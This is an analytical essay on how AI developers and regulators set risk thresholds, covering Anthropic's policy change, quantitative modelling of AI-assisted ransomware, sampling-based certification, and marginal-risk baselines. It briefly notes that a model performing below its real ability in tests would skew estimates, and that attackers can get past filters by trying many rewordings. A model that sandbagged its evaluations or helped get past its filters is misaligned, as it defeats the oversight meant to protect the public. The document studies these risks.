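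In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Each report estimates the overall risk from the company's models and explains why Anthropic went ahead with them. If that decision rests partly on how little risk a model adds to what already exists, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside review is required only when Anthropic significantly redacts the report on a highly capable model.

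Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. These results were reason enough for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but they were weak evidence for persuading other companies or governments to act.

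Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could implement some of the later safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers might take the lead.

GovAI reports a further reason, which resembles Meserve's. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Avoiding that declaration is easier with a threshold described in words than with a core damage limit, because the company only has to decide that the model isn't quite there yet, without changing an assumption in a calculation.

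In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report justifying release despite unacceptable risk would attract less attention. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

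They still came to a more positive view, because they preferred openness about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. The promise was also weaker than many people thought. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the pause and relied on this exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk.

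The argument from honesty is good, but it doesn't cover everything that changed. Version 3.0 also dropped a lower threshold for automated research, which a model would have crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that if a model crossed this threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove the threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it acted for those reasons or to avoid the obligation.

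In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its remaining threshold for automated research, although in its August risk report it had put the acceleration of progress below that level. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold commits the company only to pursue the relevant safety goals on its list. Anthropic has argued that companies are more candid when candour has less serious consequences, and its announcement fits that argument. The announcement is weak evidence, though, because investors may welcome news of rapid progress.

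### Changing the number without reducing the harm

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control. If a high score on a test of dangerous skills can delay a product, the developer has a reason to lower the score, whether or not doing so reduces the danger.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a company may not release a model that gives an uplift of more than 2.8 times, and that the model's true uplift is 3.0. If the results of trials vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3, a single trial has about a 25 percent chance of coming out below 2.8. Most trials have flaws, so after a bad result the staff may sincerely conclude that they should run a better one. The chance that at least one of three trials permits release is

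1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 58 percent.

The company could prevent this by committing in advance to count a particular trial, or by publishing all of them. It could also tighten the cut-off to 2.4, which would reduce the chance of a pass in three trials to about 7 percent. But a model with a true uplift of 2.4 would then fail half of its trials despite being within the original limit.

The NRC's other principles also make tweaking assumptions less useful. A more optimistic assumption about operators lowers the estimated core damage frequency but doesn't strengthen the containment, which staff also assess. An AI developer could likewise adopt minimum standards for security and misuse filters that apply regardless of a model's score.

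Checking the calculation also helps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects more of a risk assessment when more depends on it, and it endorses a technical standard for these assessments. Monitoring can then expose optimistic assumptions, because pumps and generators fail often enough for plant owners to compare predictions with results. AI companies could likewise check their predictions of how often users get past their filters, but not their predictions of catastrophes, which are too rare.

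Another remedy is to make less depend on exactly where the threshold is. If safeguards become gradually stricter as a model approaches a threshold, the developer gains little by moving a score from just above it to just below. Anthropic went further and removed the most burdensome consequence of crossing a threshold. Doing so weakens the incentive to deny that a model has crossed one, but it also means that crossing one triggers less protection.

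Someone with the discretion to weigh all the evidence can usually find a reason to go ahead. The NRC keeps most of the discretion for itself and holds plant owners to the numbers when they approve their own changes. AI companies mostly approve their own models, so by the same logic they should have less room for judgement than a nuclear plant's owner has under NRC review. Independent review could justify giving them more room. Anthropic argued in February that no well-established organisations existed to do this work broadly, and GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them.

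## Thresholds set on estimated harm from AI

To estimate the harm from deliberate misuse of an AI model, analysts usually multiply four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm can be in dollars or deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempts a biological attack once every ten years, that one attempt in 100 succeeds, and that a successful attack kills a million people. The expected harm is

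0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year.

An AI model that raised the chance of success to 3 in 100 would add 2,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

Most of the factors in this multiplication can't be looked up, but since late 2025 researchers have published a method for estimating them from a model's test scores. Researchers can also work backwards from a limit on harm to a test score, much as NRC staff worked back from deaths to core damage.

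### Six steps from a test score to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. They work at SaferAI, the French non-profit that scored the companies' safety frameworks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking. Existing lists gave 560 combinations for hacking, so the researchers kept realistic ones that had often happened before and in which AI seemed likely to help.
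2. Split each scenario into the four factors. They split the chance of success further, into stages that the attacker has to complete, and multiply the chances for the stages. Narrow stages are easier to estimate, but experts who estimate them may overlook other routes to the same result.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, from crime statistics and past cases.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that help to estimate the factors. The researchers use benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on a new model. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five.
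5. Ask experts to map scores to factors. For each task, the experts suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate each factor if attackers had full use of that model. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. After discussing their answers, they estimate again.
6. Combine the estimates by random sampling. A computer picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that this expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. It does this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

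To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes in the baseline, the researchers gave a security expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of data.

### Ransomware against small companies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. In one, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom.

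The estimate of how many such groups exist shows how much guesswork goes into a baseline. The researchers assumed that about 700 gangs and individuals carry out attacks with ransomware rented from larger operators, and that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40 percent of the 200 attack companies of this size, and that 40 percent of those 80 both steal and lock data, which left 32. About 29 percent of ransomware attackers get in through a software flaw, as in this scenario, so the final estimate was about ten groups.

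For attempts per group, three separate calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200. An attack has to get through nine stages with chances of success between 50 and 90 percent, which multiply to 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. Together these give

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The plausible ranges are wide:

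| Factor, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The first two factors alone give a range of 75 to 20,000 attacks a year. As a check, the researchers calculated that if everyone in the trade earned as much as these groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The comparison supports the estimate of what each group earns, but it doesn't test whether there are ten groups or forty.

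### How much AI adds

The experts mapped two benchmarks to the factors. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix. When the researchers ran their calculations in October 2025, the best results they used were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. Neither benchmark covers everything a criminal does. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they acknowledged the match was poor.

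The researchers invited 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts assessed only the ransomware scenario because it already required each of them to make 50 estimates twice. For the other scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of security specialist, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the expected loss. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated specialists' estimates gave these yearly losses:

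| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

(The $103 million is not comparable with the earlier $102 million, which came from multiplying best guesses without any sampling.)

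The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, but the uncertainty is far larger than that increase. At the October 2025 level, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. In the NRC's study of five reactors, the equivalent ratio for core damage was between 10 and 100. This comparison understates the uncertainty in the AI estimate, because the simulated specialists were all the same model and agreed with one another more than the human experts did.

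The human experts also expected AI to add much more risk than the simulated specialists did. The simulated specialists' estimates of the chances of success were on average within 6 percent of the human experts', but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts and of dollar amounts were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the rise in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks.

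In the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected loss. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way they expressed uncertainty. The method can estimate the mean of a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the baseline range for the number of criminal groups is 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, the mean is 13.5. If a specialist then narrows the range to 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10. The estimated risk drops by about a quarter, even though the most likely number of groups is still 10.

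Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could find out where they disagree, which is hard to do with a phrase such as "significantly help". This is a fair defence, because someone who thinks there are forty groups instead of ten can change that number and see the effect.

### Criticisms and later models

Several simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The researchers treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as independent, although more people would presumably attack if success became easier. They ask experts about average damage, which tends to miss the rare attack that costs a thousand times more than usual. And if a model performs below its real ability in tests, every factor that depends on its score will be too low. The estimates also leave out better defences, which pushes them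 upward, since companies will use AI to protect themselves.

The method's reliance on two benchmarks has also become a bigger weakness over time. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the method, a team member conceded that this reliance was probably the main limitation and doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about the potential impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The team was adding other indicators, such as tests on simulated networks.

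Finding experts is also a bottleneck. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that few people know both AI and a particular area of risk, and that consulting them is expensive. It found mixed evidence on whether AI models can substitute for them. One study obtained plausible and consistent estimates of hacking risks from models, while another found them unreliable in some respects. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers a framework for testing simulated expert panels before anyone depends on them.

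Estimating harm is harder still in biology, because panels have no record of attacks to consult. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that panels include people who know biological weapons, people who work on defences, and people who can interpret benchmark scores. A panel's disagreements would matter more than in hacking, because there would be no data to settle them.

Other researchers start from an assumed ability instead of a test score. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop attack tools that only elite hackers can make now. It concludes that worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, would then plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year. In a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters, the median estimate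 of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold under this assumption, to tens of billions of dollars. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. To turn this into a capability threshold, someone would still have to work out which test result shows that a model gives hackers that ability.

### From a loss limit back to a test score

Murray and colleagues suggest using their method to set thresholds. A regulator would translate a general limit on harm into a limit for each modelled scenario, then work out how strong safeguards must be to stay within it. An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a capability threshold.

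Suppose a regulator will let an AI model add at most $10 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. Analysts model one scenario, ransomware against hospitals, and judge that it represents a twentieth of the harm AI could add. The limit for this scenario is therefore $500 million a year. Without AI, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million:

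50 × 20 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million a year.

Experts then estimate the factors for AI models that solve different numbers of tasks in a 40-task benchmark:

| Tasks solved | Groups | Attempts each | Chance of success | Yearly loss | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 2% | $100 million | – |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 3% | $150 million | $50 million |
| 20 | 60 | 25 | 4% | $300 million | $200 million |
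| 30 | 80 | 30 | 5% | $600 million | $500 million |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 6% | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

The analysts set the capability threshold at 30 of the 40 tasks because a model that solves 30 adds an estimated $500 million in losses, which is their limit on harm. The threshold is therefore a surrogate for that limit. A model that solves all 40 tasks could still be acceptable if its safeguards prevented at least 55 percent of the added loss.

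Suppose the analysts were wrong about the damage, and a successful attack costs $50 million. Every loss in the table becomes ten times larger, and a model that solves 10 tasks adds $500 million, so the threshold falls from 30 to 10. If an attack instead costs $500,000, even a model that solves all 40 tasks adds only $110 million, and no score on this benchmark would reach the limit. A tenfold error in the number of groups would have the same effect, and in the real ransomware model the plausible range for that number was 1 to 40.

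The regulator also has to decide how to treat this uncertainty. If the three damage figures are equally likely, the threshold depends on the rule:

| Rule | Damage per attack that the rule uses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Use the middle value | $5 million | 30 tasks |
| Use the mean, as the NRC does | $18.5 million | About 16 tasks |
| Be 90 percent sure of staying within the limit | $50 million | 10 tasks |

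The experts' estimates are the same in all three rows, but the threshold varies by a factor of three. A regulator who announced only the $10 billion limit would leave much of the decision to whoever chose the rule.

A threshold derived this way also needs updating when conditions outside the AI model change. If hospitals improved their backups and halved an attack's chance of success at every score, the threshold would rise from 30 tasks to about 38. If criminals made each attack more expensive for the victim, the threshold would fall.

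### Dollar limits for cybercrime

The calculation has to start from a limit, and there are few candidates. The California and New York laws specify an amount of harm but no acceptable probability. Murray and colleagues use $1 billion a year in an example of a statement their method could support, but they don't argue that it is the right limit. In the example, if a model scores above some level, analysts can be 90 percent confident that the expected damage will exceed that amount.

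Lukosiute (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, provides a baseline for cybercrime damages. An update in March added descriptions of how much AI would have to help criminals to raise the total by $1 billion or $10 billion. These amounts are reference points for others to use in setting a threshold. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which introduces the report, asks whether safeguards should become necessary when, for example, AI increases cybercrime by 10 percent.

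A limit in percent and a limit in dollars can be far apart. Murray and colleagues put the yearly cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If it is $500 billion:

| Limit on what AI may add | In dollars a year | Share of all cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $50 billion | 10% |
| Lukosiute's larger amount | $10 billion | 2% |
| Lukosiute's smaller amount | $1 billion | 0.2% |
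| The NRC's fraction for deaths near reactors | $500 million | 0.1% |

The strictest threshold is a hundred times lower than the loosest. The NRC's fraction may be too strict for a technology that also helps defenders, but a 10 percent rise would be hard to call insignificant.

Nobody could confirm afterwards that harm had stayed under a $1 billion limit. According to Lukosiute, earlier estimates of the total differed by several orders of magnitude, so an increase of $1 billion would not show up in the statistics. More specific predictions are easier to check. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that each group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and companies that track hackers should be able to see whether that happens. If it doesn't, the experts' estimates for that factor were probably too high. The researchers caution that AI and crime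 are both changing fast, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of AI capability.

### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

For some AI systems, a developer can measure the failure rate instead of asking experts for an estimate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposed that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which a system must work. The developer would then test the system on a random sample of inputs and receive a certificate only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ. The authority would have to announce δ in advance, so a developer could not choose it after seeing the results.

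Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours borrowed from aviation. The total failure rate is a weighted sum over the conditions that the car meets:

P<sub>total</sub> ≈ ω<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ δ,

where ω is how often the car meets a condition and P is the chance that the brake fails in it. Suppose that the car faces glare 5 percent of the time, with a failure rate of 10 in a billion, and has a scratched lens 1 percent of the time, with a rate of 20 in a billion. Electronic noise is always present and causes failures at a rate of 0.2 in a billion. The total is

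0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.9 in a billion,

just within the limit.

To estimate each P, the developer takes images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian and adds random disturbances to them. For each disturbed image, the test records how much confidence the system has in the likeliest wrong answer. The developer fits a normal curve to these scores and uses it to calculate how often the wrong answer would win, then averages the results over many images. Finally, the developer adds a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Even if the measured failure rate is zero, the number of images needed is

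n = ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ (2δ<sup>2</sup>),

where α is the accepted chance of certifying a system that should have failed. With α at 1 percent, n is about 2.3 ÷ δ<sup>2</sup>. If the developer simply counted failures and found none, a sample of about 4.6 ÷ δ would be enough.

| Failure rate to certify | Sample by Hoeffding's inequality | Sample if the developer counts failures and finds none |
|---|---|---|
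| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 230 million | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

At a million images a second, the largest sample would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. Counting failures needs far fewer images, but it would still be very hard to collect 4.6 billion that represent real driving.

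The normal curve doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would be relying on its shape where there are no data. On such a curve, an event with a chance of one in a billion is six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 seldom includes anything beyond four. In one test on a language model, the method estimated that the model withstood 94.44 percent of small typing errors, when the true figure was 94.61 percent. That is accurate enough for a system that fails 5 percent of the time, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

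Sampling works best for frequent failures. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor rewording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. A sample of 23,000 requests would be enough to show, with 99 percent confidence, that such a rate was at most one percentage point above the measured figure.

Rare catastrophes are different, and the size of the sample is only part of the reason. Random tests can miss a narrow set of inputs that causes disaster, as Levy and Perl warn, and their certificate covers neither deliberate attacks nor conditions outside the chosen range. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will look for exactly the inputs that random sampling misses. If a filter fails on 1 in 10,000 random rewordings of a dangerous request, a criminal whose software tries 50,000 of them has a chance of

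1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 99.3 percent

of getting through at least once.

This difference also affects estimates of loss. SaferAI's researchers left safeguards out of their hacking models because they thought determined attackers could get past most of them, but they suggested adding a factor for the chance that an attacker succeeds in getting past them. In this example, a developer who took that factor from random tests would set it at 0.01 percent, and the estimated loss would be almost 10,000 times too low.

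## The arguments for proxy thresholds, harm thresholds and both together

Harm seems a poor thing to set a limit on when estimates of it can be nearly 10,000 times too low, as in the filter example. But it is unclear how much harm a limit on test scores permits. Some researchers would still set limits on harm, while most developers and lawmakers use proxies. A third group would use a limit on harm to set the proxy's threshold.

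### The case for limits on harm

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and specifying in advance which safeguards each tier requires. SaferAI's researchers hold a similar view. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call rigorous risk modelling the cornerstone of managing AI risk. The argument for this position has four premises:

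1. People worry about AI because of the deaths and losses it might cause, so those are what a limit should restrict.
2. Different dangers can cause the same kind of harm, so a limit in units of harm can treat them alike.
3. Every release already accepts some risk, whether or not anyone writes down how much.
4. A company that has seen its results will be tempted to call them acceptable, so someone should fix the limit beforehand.

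Risk limits expressed in a common unit can be added together, as American rules for rocket launches show. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total. A count of 33 solved hacking tasks and an uplift of 2.8 cannot be added in this way because they have different units. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes dividing up a total instead, through a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to the system's expected harm.

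The common unit works best for deaths and financial losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to express as estimates, and that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons between different kinds of risk. Koessler and colleagues also concede that a company could spend its safety budget consistently by estimating risks without setting a limit.

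Critics of harm thresholds usually object that estimates of harm are too uncertain to base a decision on, and that a company can exploit the uncertainty to get the answer it wants. Some of the information needed for the estimates is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

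Supporters reply that a proxy threshold contains the same uncertainty, hidden in the choice of cut-off. In the hospital ransomware example, a developer who picks a threshold of 30 tasks because it seems sensible permits ten times as much harm if an attack costs $50 million instead of $5 million. The developer has avoided estimating the damage, but the harm the threshold permits still depends on it.

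This reply is right about setting the cut-off but not about using it. Once a threshold of 30 tasks exists, evaluators can compare a new model with it without re-estimating what an attack costs. With a limit on harm, the company has to make that uncertain estimate again for every model, when it most wants to release one. The uncertainty is equally large either way, but the harm threshold gives the company more chances to bias the estimate in its favour. Koessler and colleagues suggest reducing that opportunity by giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that the person estimating how easily terrorists could obtain a pathogen doesn't also estimate whether they could release it.

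### The case for proxies

The argument for setting thresholds on capabilities or compute also has several premises:

1. A threshold restrains a company only if someone outside the company can check it.
2. Safeguards take time to build, so the warning has to come before the harm.
3. Nobody can predict how many people will attempt an attack, so a threshold should not depend on it.

Outsiders can check a proxy more easily than an estimate of harm. Governments can run their own tests of a model's capabilities, as participants noted in the OECD's account of its Paris meeting, whereas checking a risk estimate means going through the company's assumptions case by case. The advantage depends on the proxy, since a count of training operations is fairly easy to verify, but testers may need the model without its safeguards to check a capability threshold.

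The need for early warning is hard to dispute, but it is mainly an argument against waiting for observed harm. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computation the training will take, so a computation threshold can give early warning. A risk estimate made before release can also give a warning.

The premise about attackers is the weakest. A developer who sets a capability threshold without considering attackers has still made an assumption about them, because the threshold is appropriate only for some numbers of attackers. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* explains that developers can underestimate the risk if they ignore what motivates attackers, and overestimate it if they ignore the practical obstacles attackers face. The assumption can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety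 Frameworks*, ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for monitoring risk factors outside their models, such as attackers' abilities.

The main objection to proxies is that without a stated limit on harm, nobody can tell whether a proxy threshold is too strict or too lax. People usually worry that thresholds are too lax, but Koessler and colleagues think companies may also set capability thresholds too strictly, because companies ask whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and seldom ask how likely that is.

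Defenders of proxies could cite the NRC's limit on core damage, which was in use for years before anyone connected it to a limit on deaths and turned out to be strict enough. A rough threshold can be better than none, but regulators learned that this one was strict enough only because they later had a limit on deaths to compare it with.

### Using one to set the other

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then use a model of how harm occurs to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed that limit. It would make most of its decisions by comparing AI models with the resulting capability thresholds. The risk limit would justify where those thresholds are set, and the company could rely mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates.

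Companies could also compare a model's estimated risk directly with the limit on risk, as a check in case the capability thresholds are badly placed or out of date. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Because the estimates are unreliable, the limit should for now inform decisions without determining them. If estimates improve, companies and regulators could rely on the limit more.

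The proposal's weakness is how much discretion it leaves companies. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds permits too much risk and still keep that threshold, because the capability has large benefits or because the company distrusts the risk estimate. Either reason could be good, but a company that can always invoke one of them has no effective limit. Someone else would therefore have to review the decision, or the company would at least have to publish its reasons.

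The proposal dates from June 2024. By December 2025, according to SaferAI's assessment of the twelve frameworks, companies had adopted parts of it:

| Part of the method | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Amount of harm | xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for misuse. OpenAI uses thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Acceptable probability of that harm | No company |
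| Published paths from capability to harm | Meta and xAI |
| Capability thresholds | Most companies, usually in words |
| Advance justification that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within the limit | No company |

The other parts can't produce a cut-off without an acceptable probability, and no company had documented a process for choosing one. According to the SaferAI researchers, publishing an acceptable level of risk would let outsiders see if a company later relaxed it.

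### Where experts agreed and disagreed

Schuett and colleagues asked their participants in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average ratings offer some support to each position:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
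| Nobody should use compute alone to judge a risk unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| A system that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed | 0.00 |

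The experts were more willing to use both kinds of threshold than to derive one from the other. On average, they were neutral about making a risk threshold a strict rule, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. They disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by compute.

Private-sector participants were less enthusiastic about several of these ideas. They averaged −0.08 on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. On using compute to identify systems for scrutiny, they averaged −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. The private-sector group had only about 25 people, some of whom may not have worked for AI developers, but the results suggest that companies that would have to apply the combined method may resist it.

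The survey is better evidence of what specialists found reasonable in 2024 than of what works. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants doubted that they were.

### Whether the nuclear method transfers to AI

The combined method is close to what the NRC did when it worked back from deaths to core damage, and Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulators as a precedent. The arithmetic works for any kind of harm, but its usefulness for AI depends mostly on c, the chance that the event or capability counted by the threshold leads to harm.

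Nuclear analysts could calculate c, but AI experts don't agree on its value. Suppose a regulator will accept an additional chance of 1 in 100,000 a year of an attack that kills a million people. One expert thinks that releasing a model without safeguards would add 1 in 1,000, and another thinks it would add 1 in a million. The safeguards have to prevent 99 percent of the added risk if the first expert is right, but the model needs no safeguards if the second is right.

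The NRC dealt with uncertainty about c by assuming the worst. That is harder to do for AI because a model's capabilities are useful in themselves. Nobody benefits from core damage, so the only downside of an overly strict limit is the expense of extra safety measures. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that the skills that speed up drug discovery are closely related to those that could help someone make a biological weapon. If regulators assumed the worst value of c for every dangerous skill, they might block much of the useful work along with the attacks.

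Unlike the weather, attackers also adapt. Studying a containment building does not weaken it, but once a hacker publishes a way around a model's filter, c can rise overnight for everyone who reads it. Because general-purpose models have so many uses, a threshold on one capability leaves an unknown amount of risk from the others.

The reply at the OECD's Paris meeting was that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. This is partly right, because wanting to use numerical limits gave nuclear analysts a reason to improve their calculations. But the NRC took 17 years to get from its advisory committee's trial goals of 1980 to a limit on early releases. Nuclear plants changed little in that time, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

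The method should work better for cybercrime, where researchers can check some of their assumptions against records, than for biological attacks or loss of control over AI. For the latter two, working through the calculation still shows which assumptions a threshold depends on, but the resulting number deserves little trust. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues tended to agree that thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82), but also that risk thresholds for AI should draw on them (0.61).

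### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

These arguments assume a limit on total risk, or on the increase over a fixed starting point. Several developers instead compare their models with what competitors have already released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

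This reasoning makes sense for a single decision. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a new model may be burdensome and protect hardly anyone. A difference in risk is also usually easier to measure than the total risk. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards in response to a competitor only if this does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

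To apply such a clause correctly, a company has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, and competitors often keep this information private. Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing safeguards can increase total harm even when the company has perfect information. Some harms, such as bad advice on mental health, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Someone may also be able to do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

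The larger problem is that the baseline rises. In the hacking example at the start, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack was 2 percent without AI, and no model was allowed to add more than one percentage point. Suppose ten models come out in succession, and each adds 0.9 points to the risk that existed just before its release. Every one of them passes, but the yearly chance of an attack has risen to

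2 + 10 × 0.9 = 11 percent.

If every developer had to measure from the original 2 percent and include the models already released, the second model would have failed, because the total increase would have been 1.8 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

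The Frontier Model Forum's report notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. It would also make the second developer in the example responsible for risk that the first one created.

European transport regulation shows that comparison with competitors need not increase risk. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so each improvement raises the standard for the next. Under the AI companies' clauses, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

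Critics such as the author of the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* reject the concept altogether as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A commenter on the post argued that with only three to ten leading developers, the risk from any one of them should be at least a tenth of the total, so the marginal figure could not hide much. That fails when the risks are high. If each of three developers independently had an 80 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total chance would be

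1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 99.2 percent,

and with only two developers it would be 96 percent. The third could truthfully report that it added just 3.2 points.

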